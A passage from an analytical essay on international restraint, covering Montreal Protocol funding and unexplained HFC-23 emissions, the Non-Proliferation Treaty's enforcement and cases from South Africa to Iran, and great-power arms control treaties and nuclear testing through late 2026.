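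The Fund's budget is shrinking. Experts advising the treaty estimated that it needs between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica. Members meeting in Kigali in November agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The unspent money suggests that a lack of funds has not been the only thing slowing projects. Still, recipients are being offered less just as their cuts begin to take effect.

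There is also a large gap in the accounting of HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and to make non-stick plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Countries that have joined the Kigali Amendment must destroy it as far as practicable.

*Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's technical panel (TEAP), compares the HFC-23 emissions that governments report with those inferred from the atmosphere. In 2024, factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23, and governments reported that 1,003 tonnes, or about 4%, escaped. Other known sources bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. Atmospheric measurements imply emissions of about 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. If all the unexplained emissions came from these factories, roughly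 half of the HFC-23 they generated would have escaped.

Nobody has established why HFC-23 emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements exceed those that countries report. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* found that known sources other than HCFC-22 production do not account for the gap, and that measurement error is far too small to explain it. Some factories may be venting HFC-23 that they claim to destroy, or an unknown process may be producing it. Emissions have fallen from a peak of about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019.

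In Kigali, members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in the global South, or on new tools against illegal trade. The CFC-11 case suggests that this was a serious failure, because Rigby's team could find the foam makers only where there were stations downwind.

### Restraint or replacement?

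The treaty arguably changed the ingredients but not the technology. People kept using refrigerators, foam and hairspray, while the chemicals changed from CFCs to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, then to HFCs, and now increasingly to gases that do little harm to ozone or climate.

Giving up CFCs still meets the definition of restraint used here, since companies could make them and had reason to want to. But they gave up only the advantage of a CFC over its best replacement, which turned out to be small for most uses. Once factories had new equipment, few had reason to go back. Substitutes permanently lower the gain from a breach, which no threat of punishment can do, and they are probably the main reason the restraint has lasted.

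Governments did not know in 1987 how small the difference would be. They promised to halve their use of a chemical that nobody could yet replace in many of its uses. That was a gamble, even though they could have revised the schedule if it went badly.

Members mostly let a use continue where replacements were poor. Patients with asthma went on using CFC inhalers for years under an exemption for essential uses. Industrial countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, in 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had nothing as good. The United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of what it had used in 1991. The exemptions then shrank as growers found alternatives, and had almost disappeared a little over a decade later.

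## Nuclear nonproliferation: was there an enforcer after all?

Every member of the Montreal Protocol gave up the same chemicals, though some had more time to do it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is less equal. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, several of which had the engineers and money to build a bomb. Nearly all the non-nuclear members have complied. Scholars disagree about whether they did so because it suited them or because the superpowers left them little choice.

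### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) cites fears of 30 or 40. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The gap between forecast and outcome probably exaggerates the success. Kennedy was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and a country that could build a bomb did not necessarily want one. A better measure is the number of countries that took some step towards a weapon. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored the option, 17 had pursued it and 10 had acquired weapons. So 14 only explored the option, and seven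 tried to get a bomb but never did. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. The ten do not include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which sent Russia the nuclear weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

Other datasets give different totals, partly because governments hide this work and researchers define the categories differently. Singh and Way (2004) also separate exploring, pursuing and acquiring, whereas Jo and Gartzke (2007) distinguish only between having a programme and having weapons. Even acquisition can be hard to date. India exploded a device in 1974 but had no deliverable weapon until the late 1980s. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two countries can change a statistical result, so individual countries' histories are usually better evidence than the correlations.

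### The bargain and its checks

The NPT took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear powers | They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them |
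| II | All other members | They may not make or accept nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | They must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material |
| IV | All members | They may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes |
| VI | All members | They must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | They may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests |

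The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. After that, states without nuclear weapons could no longer make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, work like a bank audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect within about a month if enough weapons-usable material for one bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion.

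An audit of declared material can miss a programme that a government never declares. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while Iraq secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Iraq expanded this work after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Other governments did not learn how large the programme was until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, so the detection lag was close to ten years.

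The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to accept. It requires governments that accept it to declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and take samples that may reveal microscopic traces of undeclared material. The protocol is in force in more than 140 countries, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, have refused it.

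The treaty has another gap, which better inspection does not close. A member can build enrichment plants under Article IV, learn to run them while inspectors watch, and then leave under Article X with much of what it needs for a bomb. The IAEA cannot stop the member and can only report a breach of safeguards to the UN Security Council, where any decision to act needs nine votes and no veto, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains.

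### Who held the others back?

Coe and Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the two superpowers colluded to keep smaller states from getting the bomb. Each stood to lose influence if those states got it, and neither could easily restrain its own friends while the other armed its clients. If this is right, the United States and the Soviet Union should have cooperated on nonproliferation even when they were competing over nearly everything else.

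The United States and the Soviet Union often cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Vietnam War. In August 1977, Soviet satellites spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both sides of the Cold War made South Africa abandon the site. However, South Africa went on to build bombs without testing them.

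China is the hardest case for the collusion account, because collusion is difficult to sustain when a state that can supply weapons technology stays outside it. China had nuclear weapons from 1964 but did not join the treaty until 1992, and in the early 1980s it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two weapons.

A second account gives most of the credit to the United States. Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), argues that American governments have tried since 1945 to keep the bomb from friends as well as enemies, using treaties, security guarantees, sanctions, sabotage and threats of force. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of sanctions deters the countries with the most to lose from ever starting a nuclear programme. In his account, the sanctions Washington imposes therefore fall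 on countries that can withstand them, which is why sanctions have a poor record of stopping programmes.

Suppose 20 countries consider building a bomb. Fifteen of them depend heavily on American trade and aid, and they drop the idea. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although 16 of the 20 countries ended up without a bomb. Some of those 16 might have lost interest anyway, so the threat of sanctions may not have stopped them all. This selection problem makes enforcement look less effective than it is, whereas a similar one that Downs and his colleagues found in treaties makes compliance look more impressive than it is.

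If Miller's argument is right, then after American laws of 1976 and 1977 threatened to cut off aid to nuclear offenders, new programmes should have appeared only in countries that depended little on Washington. The programmes of Iran, North Korea and Syria fit. Pakistan fits badly, because its programme, begun in 1972, continued after the laws passed even though the country needed American help. Washington cut off most aid in 1979, restored it when winning Pakistan's support against Soviet troops in Afghanistan became more urgent, and stopped it again in 1990 after those troops had left.

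In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the countries closest to the United States joined nonproliferation agreements quickly, while others needed more persuasion, payment or pressure. Egypt does not fit this argument neatly. It has received more than a billion dollars of American military aid in most years since the 1980s, yet still rejects the Additional Protocol, largely because Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

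A gentler explanation is that American allies do not need their own bomb because the United States protects them. Consistent with this, South Korea began a weapons programme around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country in 1971. Britain and France, however, built nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO. This explanation also overlaps with the one based on pressure more than it seems to, because a protector can threaten to withdraw its guarantee. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that such threats helped to stop West Germany from seeking its own bomb.

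Other scholars look for causes within each country. Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), pointed out that a bomb can serve ambitious scientists and officers, or a government's wish for prestige, as well as defence. Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who rely on trade and foreign investment to stay in power tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme would endanger both. If she is right, a country's nuclear policy should change when a different coalition takes power, even if its enemies stay the same. India is the hardest case for her argument, because it opened its economy in 1991 but tested five nuclear devices in 1998.

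Maria Rost Rublee argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what governments thought a respectable country should do. Sweden seems a good test because it was formally neutral, had a serious weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s, and still gave it up and joined the treaty. But Swedish officers had quietly prepared to cooperate with NATO in a war, and some of them probably expected American help, so even this case does not cleanly separate the effect of norms from that of protection.

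Argentina and Brazil are better evidence that rivals can restrain one another. Both had secretly developed uranium enrichment under military rule, and supplier countries' export restrictions had slowed but not stopped them. After civilians returned to power in the mid-1980s, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Mutual inspection began before either country joined the NPT, which Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. However, the rivalry was mild, and neither government feared that the other's inspectors would gather information for an attack.

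### What happened to those that stopped, and one that didn't

American enforcement was most effective in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In the 1970s American officials made it stop work on extracting plutonium, but it later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States with details of the work. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor.

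South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger its whole relationship with the United States, including military protection and loans for power reactors. South Korea cancelled the order early in 1976. The United States could detect and stop both programmes because it was deeply involved in both countries, and neither had another protector.

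South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and given them all up, needed less outside compulsion. It had built six bombs by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. He may also have preferred not to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, joined the treaty in 1991, and in 1993 revealed what it had done. IAEA inspectors then checked its production records against the uranium that remained.

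Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory in 1991, though Moscow held the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but not to defend them. Ukraine also received money and reactor fuel, and the last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

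John Mearsheimer had predicted the danger in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) and argued that Ukraine should keep the weapons. Ukraine may not have been able to, because it would have had to gain control of the warheads and maintain them during an economic collapse, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Still, a government thinking of giving up a weapon today can hardly overlook that the promises made to Ukraine did not protect it.

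Libya is a similar warning. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear programme, which had never come close to producing a bomb, and the United States and Britain helped end Libya's isolation. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as proof that disarming was a trap.

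Within months of their first visits to North Korea in 1992, inspectors found that the country had probably extracted more plutonium than it had declared. This gave other governments fourteen years' warning before its first test. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. The administration instead agreed to supply fuel oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium program. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in January 2003 and exploded a nuclear device in October 2006.

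The Security Council responded with sanctions on North Korea, which China and Russia supported at first. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Earlier detection would not have helped much, because nobody was willing to accept the consequences of stopping North Korea from becoming a nuclear power.

### Iran

A 2015 deal between Iran and the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany was designed to slow a breakout. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock, in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its main commitments. But President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions,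 and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's threshold of 25 kilograms each. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also gives the figure of ten. Going from 60% to weapons grade, about 90%, is a short step. In every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and the other 993 are unwanted. Enriching to 60% means removing about 988 of those, and reaching 90% means removing only four more.

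On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again. The strikes that day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a clerical body later chose Mojtaba Khamenei to succeed him, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

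A memorandum in June was supposed to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that it called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. That period ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the memorandum was no longer under discussion and that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire (Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*).

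Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium remains at one site, but it cannot check. It hopes to detect within a month if enough of such material for a bomb goes missing, and by that November it had not seen any of it for 17 months. The bombing destroyed most of the known equipment, but it also left other governments knowing much less about the 60% uranium, which is the most important material.

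In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. After the previous report, in 2006, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto Council action. The Arms Control Association therefore expects little to come of the referral (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

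Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the attacks make safe access to the sites impossible and that critics are blaming the victim. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. These arguments are convenient for a government with something to hide, but Iran does face an unusually stark trade-off between transparency and security. If it tells inspectors where its uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies might use it to choose targets.

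Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026. The chairman of its parliamentary security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant. The Kremlin opposes withdrawal. Iran's government says it does not want a bomb, and in September a senior security official told Al Jazeera that the late Ali Khamenei's religious ban on nuclear weapons still applied, though he would not guarantee that it always would. 1news.az's *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory* reports that mediators from Qatar and Pakistan have proposed that Iran enrich to no more than 3.67%, the limit it accepted in 2015, in exchange for some relief from sanctions. Iran also wants a guarantee that the United States will not abandon a deal again, but no American president can reliably promise that for the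 next one.

### The third failed conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working. In May 2026 they failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a concluding document. The conference president, Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, never put his draft to a decision because he could see it would not get consensus.

The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The previous two conferences failed because the United States blocked a plan for talks on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East in 2015, and Russia objected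 in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops were occupying.

The deeper quarrel was over disarmament. The five recognized nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to specific disarmament steps. The final draft did not even ask them to begin negotiations. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its obligations under Article VI. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that by the last day, many of the treaty's usual supporters had lost enthusiasm for such a weak text.

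Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts this with the 1985 conference. Nuclear arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak, and Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor four years earlier, yet the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to get an agreed document.

A failed conference does not change any member's legal obligations, and the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement. No country has left the treaty since North Korea. The failure is therefore weak evidence that members are about to build bombs, and better evidence that the great powers no longer cooperate to protect the treaty as they once did.

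### A cartel that many of its customers wanted

The nuclear record combines a cartel with decentralized restraint, in proportions that vary by country. The five recognized nuclear powers behave like a cartel. They keep a weapon they deny to others, and they still unite against requests to give it up. But most members of the treaty never tried to build a bomb, and they benefit from it in a way that has little to do with the five. Each wants its neighbours to stay unarmed and is more willing to forgo the bomb if it can see that they are doing the same. Safeguards provide much of that evidence. For these states the situation resembles the assurance game, and they would have reason to stay in the treaty even if the superpowers lost interest.

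American pressure was probably decisive in Taiwan and South Korea, and may have been in West Germany. It was less important in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. It failed to keep the bomb from Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the outcome in Iran is still open. The United States has therefore been an enforcer mainly for countries that depended on it, which falls far short of a world enforcer. But those countries matter a great deal to the record because many were rich and technically advanced enough to build a bomb quickly. Anyone who cites the treaty as proof that equals can restrain one another has to exclude them.

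States asked to abstain must also consider who might attack them. In *Middle East Policy*, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that Iran should stay in the treaty because a dash for the bomb could provoke an attack before Iran had a weapon that could deter one. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous it is to abstain. In an invented example, a state faces a 10% chance of attack in each year that it abstains, 50% in each year of a dash, and 2% in each year after it has a working weapon. Its choice depends on how these risks add up over the years.

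| Situation | Chance of avoiding attack if it abstains | Chance of avoiding attack if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, with a two-year dash | 35% | 21% |
| Ten years, with a one-year dash | 35% | 42% |
| Twenty years, with a two-year dash | 12% | 17% |
| Ten years, with a two-year dash, and a yearly risk of only 3% for a state that abstains | 74% | 21% |

Mousavian's advice is sound in the first row, but it fails if the state can finish the weapon faster or looks further ahead. The last row has the most reassuring result for the treaty, which comes from making abstention safer without changing the danger of rushing to build the weapon.

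Threats of force can therefore strengthen or weaken restraint. A threat to attack only if a country rushes to build a bomb strengthens it, but an attack on a country that has not decided to build one makes abstaining look more dangerous, both there and in any other country that expects the same treatment. The attackers say that Iran was already heading for a weapon, and governments that believe them will draw a different lesson from the attack than governments that don't.

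## Arms limits between great powers: how long does restraint last?

Nobody had the leverage over the United States, the Soviet Union or imperial Japan that Washington had over South Korea and Taiwan. The best-known limits these powers accepted on their own forces lasted 13 to 31 years.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year but slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count overstates how often rivals choose to restrain each other, because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

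### Why upheaval can help

Vaynman finds that agreement becomes more likely when politics inside a rival state is unsettled, for example after a change of leader. Other governments then become less sure how that state will behave. They are most uncertain when they think it is as likely to want to cheat as to comply.

This doubt can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that trusted each other may have had an informal, unmonitored understanding. When they become less sure of each other, they hedge by writing it down and exchanging some information. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. When they become less sure that the other side would cheat, they may risk one, but only with intrusive inspections.

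An invented example shows why monitoring differs between agreements. Suppose that, to a state, no agreement is worth 0, and an informal understanding is worth 3 if its rival is honest and −5 if the rival cheats. Light reporting changes these values to 2.7 and −3.3, because it costs a little and catches some cheating. Intrusive inspection changes them to 1.5 and −0.5, because it catches most cheating but costs more and may expose military secrets.

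| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Light reporting | Intrusive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | Informal understanding |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Light reporting |
| 60% | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.3 | Intrusive inspection |
| 90% | −4.2 | −2.7 | −0.3 | No agreement |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat from 10% to 25% still thinks the rival is probably honest, and one that lowers its estimate from 90% to 60% still expects cheating. Both have only become less certain, but both now prefer a formal agreement.

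Vaynman's main case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). At a meeting with President Reagan that September, his advisers argued about how much inspection to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had also been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the scandal over his officials' secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

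However, the effect of uncertainty is hard to separate from the effect of good news. Gorbachev was unpredictable, but he also wanted to cut military spending, and that alone might have produced a treaty. Vaynman accepts that states sometimes reach agreements in stable times too.

### Four treaties

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Naval attachés, spies and published reports | August 1923 to December 1936 |
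| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | October 1972 to June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | June 1988 to August 2019 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons ready for use | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023, and satellites | February 2011 to February 2026 |

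The Washington treaty, signed in 1922, stopped a naval arms race. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. All three scrapped or cancelled ships they had already ordered. Japanese admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its delegates could settle for less. Japan accepted 60%, and in return Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

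The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The radar was unfinished, so the Americans had found the breach before it brought any military benefit. Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute, and in 1989 Soviet officials admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

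The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile rather than capping its numbers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008, and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied that the missile's range was long enough to violate the treaty.

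New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not let Americans into nuclear sites while they were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

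Russia seems to have largely kept that promise. The United States never accused it of breaking the limits, according to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report carried by WHEE. But American officials became less certain once the inspections and data stopped. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the previous year.

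### Where the competition went

A limit on one weapon gives a navy or an army a reason to spend its money on another. The Washington treaty capped cruisers, fast warships smaller than battleships, at 10,000 tons each, but didn't limit how many a country could build. Few earlier cruisers had been that big, but within a few years all five navies were building to the limit, and some of the Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded it.

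Talks on limiting cruisers failed in Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits that lasted a few years. The treaty was so unpopular with Japanese nationalists that one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds.

The treaty also let countries convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Admirals in 1922 still thought of carriers mainly as support for battleships, so the negotiators had limited the battleships they considered most important, but carriers mattered more in the next war.

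In 1972, alongside the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both put several warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three and the Soviet SS-18 up to ten. This was probably worse than a race in single-warhead missiles, because multiple warheads make striking first look much more attractive. If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads each, an attacker can aim two warheads at every enemy missile using only 20 of its own. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has.

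The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so the United States kept making sea-launched cruise missiles. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired one from a launcher on land. New START did not cover short-range nuclear weapons or Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has since tested.

A limit can still be useful when states shift to weapons it does not cover. Japanese naval spending fell sharply after 1922, and cruisers were much cheaper than the battleships Japan had planned. The limit's value depends on whether the new weapon is as dangerous as the old one and how much of the old weapon's budget is spent on it.

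### The halt in nuclear testing

The United States' and Russia's halt in nuclear test explosions has outlasted all four treaties, although the agreement behind it, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has never taken effect. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and needs ratification by 44 named countries. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not ratified it, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

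Even so, nuclear testing has fallen sharply. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring, reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years after 1945, about one every nine days, and fewer than a dozen announced in the next thirty (Floyd 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan held short series of tests in 1998. North Korea, the only country to test in this century, last did so in September 2017.

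A worldwide network monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive traces. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified. Floyd says it can identify a test equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but none can take place until it enters into force.

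On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that his order went to the Department of War, which does not test warheads. Some listeners thought he meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and later statements by his officials did not settle it.

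In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its old site, Lop Nur, on 22 June 2020. China denies the charge. The network had recorded two tremors near the site, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for anyone to identify the cause with confidence. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR also found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake.

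DiNanno said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an American scientific review which found that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons, far below the network's threshold. A country might use such a test to check a weapon's safety or improve its design, but not to prove that a large new warhead works. The network therefore protects the most valuable part of the ban, on tests of large new warheads, but may miss smaller tests.

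No state had openly resumed nuclear testing by 9 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, urged all nuclear powers to keep their moratoria and said that Russia would respond in proportion if any of them tested. He also thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a resumption, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

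The current halt in nuclear testing is close to the unwritten one that Schelling described in 1960, but it benefits the United States more than China. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, while China is known to have carried out only 45. The Americans already have the most data, which they now use in computer simulations, so a new round of tests would probably teach China more. Self-interest therefore easily explains American restraint, which makes China's more impressive, if China has in fact kept to the halt.

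### After New START

Before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. But when a journalist asked the White House press secretary whether the two sides had agreed to keep observing the terms, she answered "Not to my knowledge", according to Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*. Neither government has confirmed any informal limit, and the reported six months are long over.

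The two countries still follow some Cold War practices. They warn each other before certain missile launches and keep centres open around the clock for urgent messages. These measures make an accidental war less likely, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

China was never part of New START. Tandon cites estimates by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700, so at 100 a year China would need roughly three decades to catch up. Chinese officials say it is unfair to ask them to join disarmament talks while the gap is so wide. American officials worry about China's growth rate and about facing two large rivals at once. Russia wants Britain and France included.

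On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and announced no talks on reducing weapons (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

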